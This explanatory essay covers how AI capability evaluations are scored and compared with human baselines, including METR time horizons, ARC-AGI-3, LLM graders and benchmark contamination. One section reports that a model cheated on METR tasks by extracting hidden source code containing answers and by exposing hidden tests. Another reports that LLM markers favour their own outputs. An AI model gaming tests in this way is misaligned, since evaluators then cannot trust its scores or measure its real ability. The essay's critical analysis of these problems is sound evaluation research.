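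Markers usually assume that when a candidate's answer differs from the key, the candidate is wrong. That is reasonable when the person who wrote the key knows much more than the candidate, but less so as models approach that person's level. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that may be a good reason to check the key. It doesn't prove the key wrong, since models also share mistakes. Epoch finished a human review before it changed the scores.

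### Marking an attempt to cheat

Even with a perfect answer key, an evaluator has to decide what to do when a model gets the expected result by a forbidden method. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

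The treatment of these attempts changes the estimate of Sol's time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

| METR counts cheating as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so this model's would be below 20 hours under the first rule, about 20 hours under the second and above 20 hours under the third.

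Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done as instructed. But the resulting score may understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly.

Leaving the attempts out assumes that Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, the estimate is too high. Leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

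Counting the attempts as successes measures how well Sol gets past the tests by any means. That might interest someone worried about a model that evades controls, but it doesn't measure skill at the software tasks METR set. The result is also far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

The rule for scoring cheating also affects comparisons with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counts as failure. All three estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating, since an undetected shortcut counts as an honest success. METR says the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, relying partly on the general trend and on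 other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

### Models as markers

A program can check a number against an answer key, but it can't easily tell whether an essay is clear or medical advice is sound. People can, but they take a long time to mark thousands of answers, so evaluators often have a language model do it.

Humanity's Last Exam uses a model for a fairly simple form of marking. OpenAI's o3-mini received the correct answer and had to decide whether the candidate's final answer matched it, without trying to solve the problem. It also marked its own answers, which had the highest score at launch, but with a fixed answer to compare against, there was little scope for bias in its own favour. A different model, GPT-4o, marked the answers during screening, when a marking mistake could let in a question that a model had answered correctly. The instructions for reviewers warned them about this.

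A marker that judges quality has much more freedom. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines *self-preference* as a model rating its own text above text by people or other models when human readers consider the texts equally good. The researchers found it in all three leading models they tested, and each model could also tell its own writing from other writing more often than chance. When further training made a model better or worse at recognising its own text, its self-preference rose or fell too.

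However, a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model comparing its answers with a much weaker model's might always choose its own and always be right. Counting how often a model picks its own answers therefore doesn't separate bias from good judgment.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the marker. If a model ranks its own answer to a medical question first, and outside judges on average rank the same answer third, the difference can't come from the quality of the answer. Every model in the study ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the order of the answers and how generous each marker was in general. The outside judges could also have faults, but they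 are unlikely to have been too harsh on each model in turn.

Hiding the authors' names, the usual remedy in human exams, hardly helps. The markers favoured their own answers even when they didn't know who had written them, and revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. They may favour text that resembles what they would write themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the marker. That research also finds that markers favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly, so using a different model from the same company may not be enough to avoid the bias.

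A marker can also approve a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake. Suppose again that model A answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a true score of 60%, and that a marker without a key accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one. If A marks its own work, it accepts all 1,000 answers and scores 100%. If model B marks A's work instead, with the same ability but independent mistakes, it accepts only about 360 of A's 600 correct answers, because it is wrong about the other 240. If their wrong answers never match, A's score falls to about 36%.

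## The human score used for comparison

A human baseline comes from an experiment on people, which can go wrong in as many ways as a test of a machine. If a model correctly answers 60% of a test's arithmetic questions, a journalist could call that better or worse than human, depending on who else took the test. Ten-year-olds might score 20% and accountants 95%, but the accountants might drop to 50% without their calculators or a reason to concentrate.

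### Practice for people only

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", one clause sits inside another. A reader has to match "holds" with "man", although the plural "cabinets" comes just before it. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested several language models on sentences of this kind in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022). The models almost always preferred the right verb when the inner clause was short, as in "that the man holds". When a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinets" separated the inner noun from its verb, the models did worse than chance. People had done better in an earlier experiment, so the models seemed to lack an ability that people have.

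Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the people had been better prepared than the models. The experimenters had given them instructions, a practice block of 40 sentences covering every type in the experiment, and feedback. The models had received each test sentence with no introduction.

Lampinen put a few example sentences at the start of the prompt, much less material than the people had received. Without examples, the large models he tested also struggled with the hardest sentences. With them, the models consistently made fewer errors than people had, and handled sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences.

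A few examples probably didn't teach the models English grammar, and the people had more chance to learn during the experiment than the models did. To find out how well people and models handle such sentences unprepared, a researcher should test both without practice. Lampinen's evidence suggests that neither would do well on the hardest sentences.

### How ARC-AGI-3 uses its human players

Most benchmarks report a human score beside the machine's, but ARC-AGI-3 builds the human result into the machine's score. When the puzzle games came out in March 2026, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. The score for each completed level was

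level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the reference player took 10 actions, a system that took 20 scored 25%. By the same rule, a person who took 14 would have scored 51%, even if most other people needed more.

The ARC Prize Foundation changed the rule in April. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route, so one lucky player could set a standard that others had no fair chance of meeting. The foundation now uses the median player among those who finished the level as the reference, or the slower of the middle two if the number of finishers is even. The maximum score is 115%. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* still gave these rules in November 2026.

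Suppose seven of ten people finish a level, in 8, 10, 12, 14, 17, 20 and 30 actions, and an AI system takes 20.

| Player | Actions | March rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best person | 10 | 100% | 115% |
| Median finisher | 14 | 51% | 100% |
| AI system | 20 | 25% | 49% |
| Person who never finishes | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten people | – | 39% | 58% |

The system's score nearly doubles although it plays as before. In practice, the change added only about half a percentage point, according to ARC Prize. AI scores were close to zero at the time, so even doubling them would have made little difference. The change also has no effect on levels that only two or three people finish, because the second-best finisher and the median finisher are the same person.

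Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so a system that finishes only the first four can't score above 10/15, or 67%. A system that finishes all five can offset extra actions on one level with bonuses from others. If it takes 7% fewer actions than the reference player on each of the first four levels, it gets 115% for each, and it can take 19% more actions than the reference player on the last level and still score 100% for the game. A score of 100% therefore doesn't require matching the median player on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

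The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives a slightly different formula that applies the cap before squaring, so a level could earn 132%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, which is consistent with applying the cap after squaring. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software, also applies it after squaring.

To save money, the foundation stops a system that has used five times the reference number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible, because the system could have earned at most 4% for that level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a system stopped on level 2 also can't attempt the later levels, which are worth more. People instead had a time limit of 30 minutes, with a prompt to finish after 20.

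### "Humans can solve 100%"

The foundation's claim that people can solve all of the games is true because its selection process guaranteed it. The team tried out 414 candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco and released 135. It considered a game for release only if at least two people had finished it, and sent the others back to their designers.

A typical player did much worse. For the 25 public games, ARC Prize lists 342 plays and 145 complete solutions, so 42% of plays succeeded. All 10 people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. The "median" player on the last level of sp80 is therefore the slower of two people, and another dozen testers might have set quite a different standard.

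OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. That is higher than 42% because players also get credit for levels they complete in games they don't finish. OpenAI had a reason to publish a low figure for people, since its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on those games with the company's preferred settings. Even so, the choice of human score greatly changes the gap between people and Sol, from about 62 points if people are set at 100% to about 10 points if the average person is set at 48%.

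Earlier ARC puzzles produced a similar contrast. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which online workers averaged 64% on a public evaluation set, but for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten people assigned found the solution. To compare a machine with the 99% figure, a tester would have to try ten different models on each task and count the task as solved if any model succeeded.

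The averages for ARC-AGI-3 may also overstate human performance a little. The foundation excluded participants who had apparently misunderstood the bonus for each game solved and so skipped quickly through the games, and it counted a session as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to find out what people can do when they try, but a model that gives up early still gets a low score.

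### Fewer moves than the median player

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels when run at maximum reasoning effort in the harness that preserved its private reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt describing the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark."

The median covers only people who finished the level, so Astra beat a typical successful player, which is harder than beating the average tester but easier than beating the best one.

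But counting moves may favour the machine. The foundation paid testers about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, so the testers had more reason to finish quickly than to save moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a second, whereas working out the answer first might take a minute. Astra's reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. Astra could also write out its working, while the testers had no scratch pad.

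Astra's completion rate is better evidence than its move count. Under the scoring rules, it could only have scored 98.6% in that run by finishing nearly every level. The run used the unpublished games, for which no average human score is available, but the testers' 42% completion rate on the public games makes it very likely that Astra is better at this kind of game than the average tester.

Some of the earlier human advantage may have come from seeing the games as pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official benchmark, completed every level of all five, and it no longer needed more moves than people did. The conversion couldn't preserve all the spatial logic, so the text versions may have been easier in other ways.

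When comparing costs, it is also hard to decide what to count for people. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a tester's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. But the foundation paid testers about $14 a game, based on about nine games per session, plus the bonuses.

### An inflated picture of people

The average tester finished fewer than half of the games, so the statement that humans solve 100% of them may lead readers to imagine a person who can solve them all. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence *anthropofabulation*. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he traces it to introspection and cultural tradition, which suggest that human thought is more rational and less dependent on its surroundings than it is. In some comparisons, for example, researchers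 tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, without accounting for the effect of the caregiver's presence on the children.

Buckner thinks critics of neural networks undercount a child's examples when they complain that a network needs millions of pictures to learn what a child learns from one object. People need about 10 to 12 images a second to see continuous motion. At ten a second, an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 views of it, from different angles and distances, though people would ordinarily count this as one example. The brain may also replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

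Critics reply that people can learn to recognise and draw an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once. Buckner answers that people can do this only after long practice with other characters, and that this practice should be counted too. He makes a similar complaint about rival computer models that learn characters from one example, because programmers build much of the necessary knowledge into them.

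His argument shows that "one example" is the wrong figure for the infant, but tens of thousands may be too high. An infant would learn much less about toys in general from thousands of nearly identical views of one toy than from photographs of thousands of different toys. The gap in language also remains large after this correction. A common estimate is that a child encounters up to about 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large language models on trillions. People seem to learn language from far less material than these models need, even if they need more than the critics supposed.

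### Whose hours METR counts

METR's time horizons express a model's ability in hours of human work, so the human baseline supplies the unit of measurement. METR pays people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For a task that several people complete, it uses the geometric mean of their times. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

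Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%. If a model has a horizon of 4 hours and *β* is 0.7, it has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, so a model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

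If every person had worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, with no change in what the models did, so the choice of testers matters a good deal. METR mostly recruits professionals with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, but they are usually new to the code they work on. On some jobs from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

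METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure. If the contractors' ratio held for METR's other tasks, staff who knew the code could do 11 hours of an outsider's work in roughly 40 minutes to a little over two hours. A manager who wants to know whether Sol could replace a new contractor would need the 11-hour figure, while one thinking of replacing the person who wrote the software would need the shorter estimate.

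Failed attempts cause another problem, as they do in ARC-AGI-3. Leaving them out can make hard tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the models' time horizons look shorter too. Suppose one engineer finishes a task in 2 hours, another takes 8, and a third gives up. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 4 hours, but it would have been 6.3 if the third engineer had persisted and finished in 16. For some of the longest tasks, METR has no timed successes and relies on estimates.

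### A ranking that depends on the clock

METR's RE-Bench (2024) shows that a time limit can determine whether people or machines score higher. It has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster without changing what it does. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and compared them with AI agents built on models from 2024.

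| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the people |
| 8 hours | The people scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The people scored about twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they made progress while the experts were still getting to know the problem. The experts then gained more from additional time. Whether AI or the experts did better at research engineering therefore depended on how much time they were given.

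The human score in the 32-hour comparison comes from separate, shorter attempts, which METR combined by keeping the best result. The score is therefore closer to what four experts could achieve independently than to what one could achieve in four days. The agents' time was also divided among repeated attempts. The comparison would have been different with a limit on money instead of hours, because an hour of an agent's time cost much less than an hour of an expert's.

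The experts' results varied widely. About 18% of their attempts scored zero after eight hours, while 24% matched or beat the reference solution. An agent could therefore outperform some of these experts and score far below others. The agents of 2026 are much stronger than those in the study, so the point at which people overtake them will have moved, if people still overtake them at all.

### Standards for human baselines

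Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models for a 2025 position paper, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support many comparisons between people and machines, including claims of "super-human" performance. Their checklist covers the whole experiment, from design and recruitment to analysis and reporting.

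A checklist can't make a poor sample representative. But if a team accurately reports that it tested only five of its own colleagues, readers can see that the result may not apply to professionals in general, and other researchers can repeat the comparison with a better sample.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out similar requirements for developers' reports on whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer that uses a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should also describe the testing conditions, the resources participants could use and any differences from the model's test. If it summarises the human results with something other than a mean or the measure it used for the model, it should explain why. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical,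 and give readers something else to compare the model with.

These details matter for safety decisions because a model that does worse than leading virologists may still outperform anyone a would-be attacker could hire. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria and found noticeable gaps.

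### Above which humans?

"Above human level" might mean better than the average adult, a typical professional or the best person in the world. The meaning of the comparison depends on who took the test, how many there were and how the researchers recruited them. It also depends on whether the people and the machine had the same instructions, practice, tools and time, and on what the people stood to gain by doing well.

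A reader also needs to know how the researchers turned the results into one number. They may have left out people who failed, or compared a machine's best run with a person's only attempt. If the human sample was small, the reader should look for a margin of error on the human score as well as the machine's.

According to the published facts, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels in unfamiliar puzzle games. The players came from a panel of about ten members of the public, who had no scratch pad and earned $5 for each game they finished. The 96% figure doesn't measure how Astra compares with the fastest of those players, or with people whom the foundation paid to save moves.

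## What a passed test shows about a machine

A machine can outscore a well-chosen group of people and still lack the ability a test is meant to measure, because its method may work on few questions beyond those in the test. Evaluators therefore need to know how the machine got its answers. But they can also misjudge a machine by dismissing a method that works just because no person would use it.

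### Questions the machine has seen before

*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. Software that collects text from the internet for a developer may copy the benchmark or a page that discusses one of its questions. Filtering out exact copies doesn't remove reworded ones.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject, and flagged a question if the results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. They flagged 13.8% overall and 67% in philosophy, though the philosophy figure is six questions out of nine. This shows that the flagged questions are online, but not that any model learned from them.

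The researchers estimate that contamination adds about four percentage points to scores. They calculated this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4. They didn't measure the effect, which would have required comparing scores on flagged and unflagged questions.

In a more direct test, they hid one wrong option in each question and asked six models to supply it. GPT-4o reproduced the exact wording 15.6% of the time, and Qwen3-235B 21.4%. The exact wording of a wrong answer is usually hard to guess, but it can sometimes be worked out from the other options. If three options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", anyone can work out that the fourth is "false, false".

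The paper's headline figure is much higher, with signs of memorisation on 72.5% of questions. But this includes cases where a model filled in a single missing word, which is close to what developers train language models to do. The researchers didn't try the same test on questions that no model could have seen, so they can't say how often a model would succeed by guessing.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to refer to key people and things indirectly. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, though another table in the paper gives the original accuracy as 66%. Indirect wording may make a question harder for people too. GPT-4o did better on plain paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The study gives some reason to think models have seen MMLU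 questions, but not a reliable estimate of how much this raises their scores.

### Similar questions and accidental clues

A model may not need to have seen the exact question to answer it correctly. It can piece an answer together from similar questions and answers in its training data, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls *approximate retrieval*. Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a model can do this without having the general ability the benchmark is meant to test.

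Kambhampati's group tested models on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the puzzles. When the group renamed the actions, changing "pick up" to "attack", for instance, but left the logic unchanged, GPT-4's success rate fell below 5%, as we would expect if it had been adapting familiar block puzzles. But misleading names are themselves an obstacle, and would probably slow people down too. The weakness also shrank considerably within two years. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the renamed ones.

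A *shortcut* is an accidental pattern in a test that leads to right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a benchmark that asks which of two assumptions makes an argument work. The language model BERT scored up to 77%, close to the 80% that untrained people scored. But when only one of the two options contained the word "not", that option was correct 61% of the time, and other common words gave similar clues.

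For each question, Niven and Kao added a version that negated the argument's conclusion, which made the other option correct. The word "not" then no longer favoured either answer, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Like Clever Hans, BERT had been relying on a cue that the testers didn't know they were giving.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of candidates. The claim became a standard example of how capable language models were.

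Eric Martínez re-examined the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam in "Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance" (2024). He found that this figure was close to GPT-4's percentile among candidates who sit the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Among those who had passed, he estimated that it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how its essays had been marked.

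Martínez corrected the claim about how many candidates GPT-4 had beaten, but its answers were the same in all these comparisons and its reported score was still a pass. Neither percentile could show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job, which involves much that the exam doesn't test.

### The right grid and the right rule

One way to find out how a model got its answer is to ask for its reasoning. Mitchell's group did this with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that each test a simple idea, such as inside and outside. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and must make the same change to a new grid.

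In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave three models 480 of these problems and asked each for the new grid and the rule behind it. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. People had worked from images in an earlier study. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

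The table shows results for models that could run Python code. The rule column counts intended rules whether or not the grid was correct. For text, it combines the paper's separate figures for correct and incorrect grids.

| Solver | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29% | 40% |
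| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 24% |
| People, images | 73% | at least 54% |

With text input, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did. But 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 9% for people, counting only grids where researchers could classify the person's rule. Judging o3 by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate how often it found the intended rule.

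With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models found the intended rule. Gemini found it four times as often as it produced the correct grid. The models often misjudged the size of a grid in an image, so they could understand the rule and still draw the result wrongly. Accuracy also exaggerates o3's lead over Gemini, since o3 was five times as accurate but found the intended rule less than twice as often.

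In the text results, Claude found the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the correct grid, which doesn't fit the pattern of overestimation. The human figure is a minimum because the earlier study collected rules only for correct grids, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of those.

A model's stated rule may not describe how it solved the puzzle. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing rules with grids, and the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. They also ran each model three times on 48 of the problems, and it gave the same type of rule every time on only about 55% of them. The percentages therefore describe general tendencies better than how a model solves any particular puzzle.

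### Whether an unintended rule is a failure

In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and must return the one in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often and pick the second smallest. The rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it did not involve finding the middle colour.

If the task is only to find a rule that fits the examples, Claude succeeded. The examples fit both rules, so the puzzle is partly at fault. People saw colours, not digits, so they couldn't have used the digits' order. Nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they saw the grids as numbers.

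The answer doesn't show that Claude can recognise the middle of a row. Assigning different digits to the colours could make Claude's rule give the wrong answer, while the intended rule would still work. So whether the unintended rule is a failure depends on what the tester wants to conclude from the answer.

A tester can find out which rule a model is using by keeping the examples and writing a new test row for which the two rules give different answers. She can also change the examples so that the digits no longer provide a shortcut, and see whether the model then finds the middle. A model that fails the first test but passes the second can recognise the middle, but used the shortcut when the examples allowed it.

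Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the public ARC-AGI puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&". The rules stayed the same, but the symbols had no numerical order to exploit. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers suggest that training had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits.

A grid of punctuation marks may also be harder for a model to read, which could explain some of the drop. Shuffling the digits among the colours would be a better control, because the format would stay familiar while the old numerical patterns disappeared. GPT-5.2 still solved nearly two-thirds of the puzzles with symbols, so most of its success didn't depend on the digits.

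*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) made it harder to pass by luck, with 1,600 newly generated puzzles on the same ideas and ten test grids for each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the publicly downloadable models tested, solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. A tester who used one grid per puzzle would have credited the model with many rules that it couldn't apply consistently.

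However, failing one grid in ten doesn't prove that a model has the wrong rule. A model that knows the rule but errs on 10% of grids would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Across all the language models, average accuracy was 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new set. Contamination may have raised the first figure, but the new puzzles may also be harder.

The same study suggests that giving more examples can help. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it did so on 58%. When there are more examples, fewer accidental rules fit them all. The small network's first score was therefore a poor guide to what it could learn. Qwen saw only three examples, so it can't be compared directly with the network trained on 24.

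### Methods no person would use

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a machine can't have an ability if it works differently from people, however well it performs. They propose judging a method by how general and flexible it is. A machine that adds by a general method is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, but one that looks up sums in a table is not, because it can't do a sum that is missing from the table.

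For example, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained it on about 30% of these, and it learned to do nearly all the others correctly. It turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry. People don't do this when they work out what time it will be in five hours. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, the network was competent at addition on this clock, though it hadn't learned to add on a clock of any other size.

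Critics can reply that unhuman methods often fail in situations that people would find easy. KataGo, a Go program, plays better than any person. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. Its best-known trick was to encircle a group of KataGo's stones, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. Good human players could learn the trick and use it too.

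KataGo's weakness is consistent with Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, because they would also treat it as a lack of generality. The disagreement is about what to expect before anyone has looked for weaknesses. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that an unfamiliar method has unfamiliar weaknesses, but has to find one before concluding that the method fails. A defender can't rely on a high score either, since KataGo had an excellent record before anyone found its weakness.

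A machine may also divide up a subject differently from its testers. Mondorf and colleagues examined how Qwen represented their puzzles internally. In 73% of comparisons at the layer where the pattern was clearest, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, were closer together than two that required different operations. The figure was about 65% for the designers' own concepts, such as inside and outside, and chance would give 50%. Qwen seems to have grouped the puzzles into fairly abstract categories that cut across the designers' own. The researchers didn't establish that it uses these groupings to solve the puzzles.

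### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at UC San Diego. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence at a human level. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their main premise is that we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence we use to judge people. We judge whether other people understand from what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads.

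Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence in a comment by Chen and colleagues. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude almost everyone. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a body or a human way of thinking.

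It would be unfair to demand perfection from machines alone. But the same behaviour can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, so treating them differently isn't necessarily prejudice. Suppose 90% of candidates with an ability pass a certain test, whether they are people or machines. Only 1% of people without the ability pass, but 50% of machines without it do, because they have memorised similar questions. If we start by giving a candidate a 50% chance of having the ability, a pass should make us about 99% confident that a person has it, but only 64% confident that a machine does.

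The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar objection in the comments at Daily Nous. We can recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, he wrote, but we would need to look more carefully if we knew that people had been making convincing imitations. He went further and said that no output alone could establish intelligence, citing the possibility of a huge lookup table like Block's. That possibility shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but they could still be evidence of it. A tester can make a pass more informative by using new questions that a memorising machine would probably fail.

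Chen and colleagues' definition is another problem. It begins with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. One commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that this standard is itself human-centred, so it is odd to dismiss the demand for physical skills as anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that it moves from general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same.

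Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that Chen and colleagues mistake high scores for general intelligence. It says general intelligence requires flexible and reliable performance in new situations, which benchmarks rarely test. It also argues that very different processes can produce similar answers, and that language models only approximate intelligence statistically.

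Researchers can test the claim that models do badly in new situations, because it is about behaviour. The separate claim that models work by statistical approximation is about mechanism, and it doesn't show that they lack general intelligence unless the approximation fails. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system that did this through statistical approximation would still meet the definition.

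In their best example, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people were more likely to withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident. A test that compared only the final ratings would miss this. But it is still a difference in behaviour, so a test that also measured confidence would reveal it without anyone looking inside the model.

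Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of companies see meaningful returns. These results depend on prices, laws and how quickly companies change their habits, as well as on what the models can do.

The dispute is therefore partly about how models and people cope with the same unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra finished nearly every level of the unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3, which is better evidence of flexibility than an olympiad medal. The result isn't conclusive, because the public games had shown developers what to expect, and success in games doesn't establish reliability in other kinds of work.

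### Whether to discount behaviour altogether

People readily see minds in things that don't have them. Users became attached to the chatbot ELIZA, although it followed simple rules. Some researchers conclude that we can learn nothing about a machine's mental abilities from its behaviour unless we have a theoretical reason to think it could have them, such as evidence that it connects words with things in the world.

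*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a rule under which passing a test changes the probability that a machine has an ability only once we know whether the machine has the relevant theoretical feature. Rushing argues that this rule has an absurd consequence. It would undermine much of the work of evaluators who look for dangerous abilities, such as deception, because they have to rely largely on behaviour.

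Suppose the chance that a machine has the ability is as follows.

| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 80% | 20% |
| Fails the test | 60% | 0% |

In either column, machines that pass are more likely to have the ability than machines that fail. If half the machines that pass and half those that fail had the feature, the overall chance of having the ability would be 50% after a pass and 30% after a failure, so the test would be informative. The rule requires the test to be uninformative, so the feature has to be more common among machines that fail. If a third of those that pass and two-thirds of those that fail have it, the overall chance is 40% after either result.

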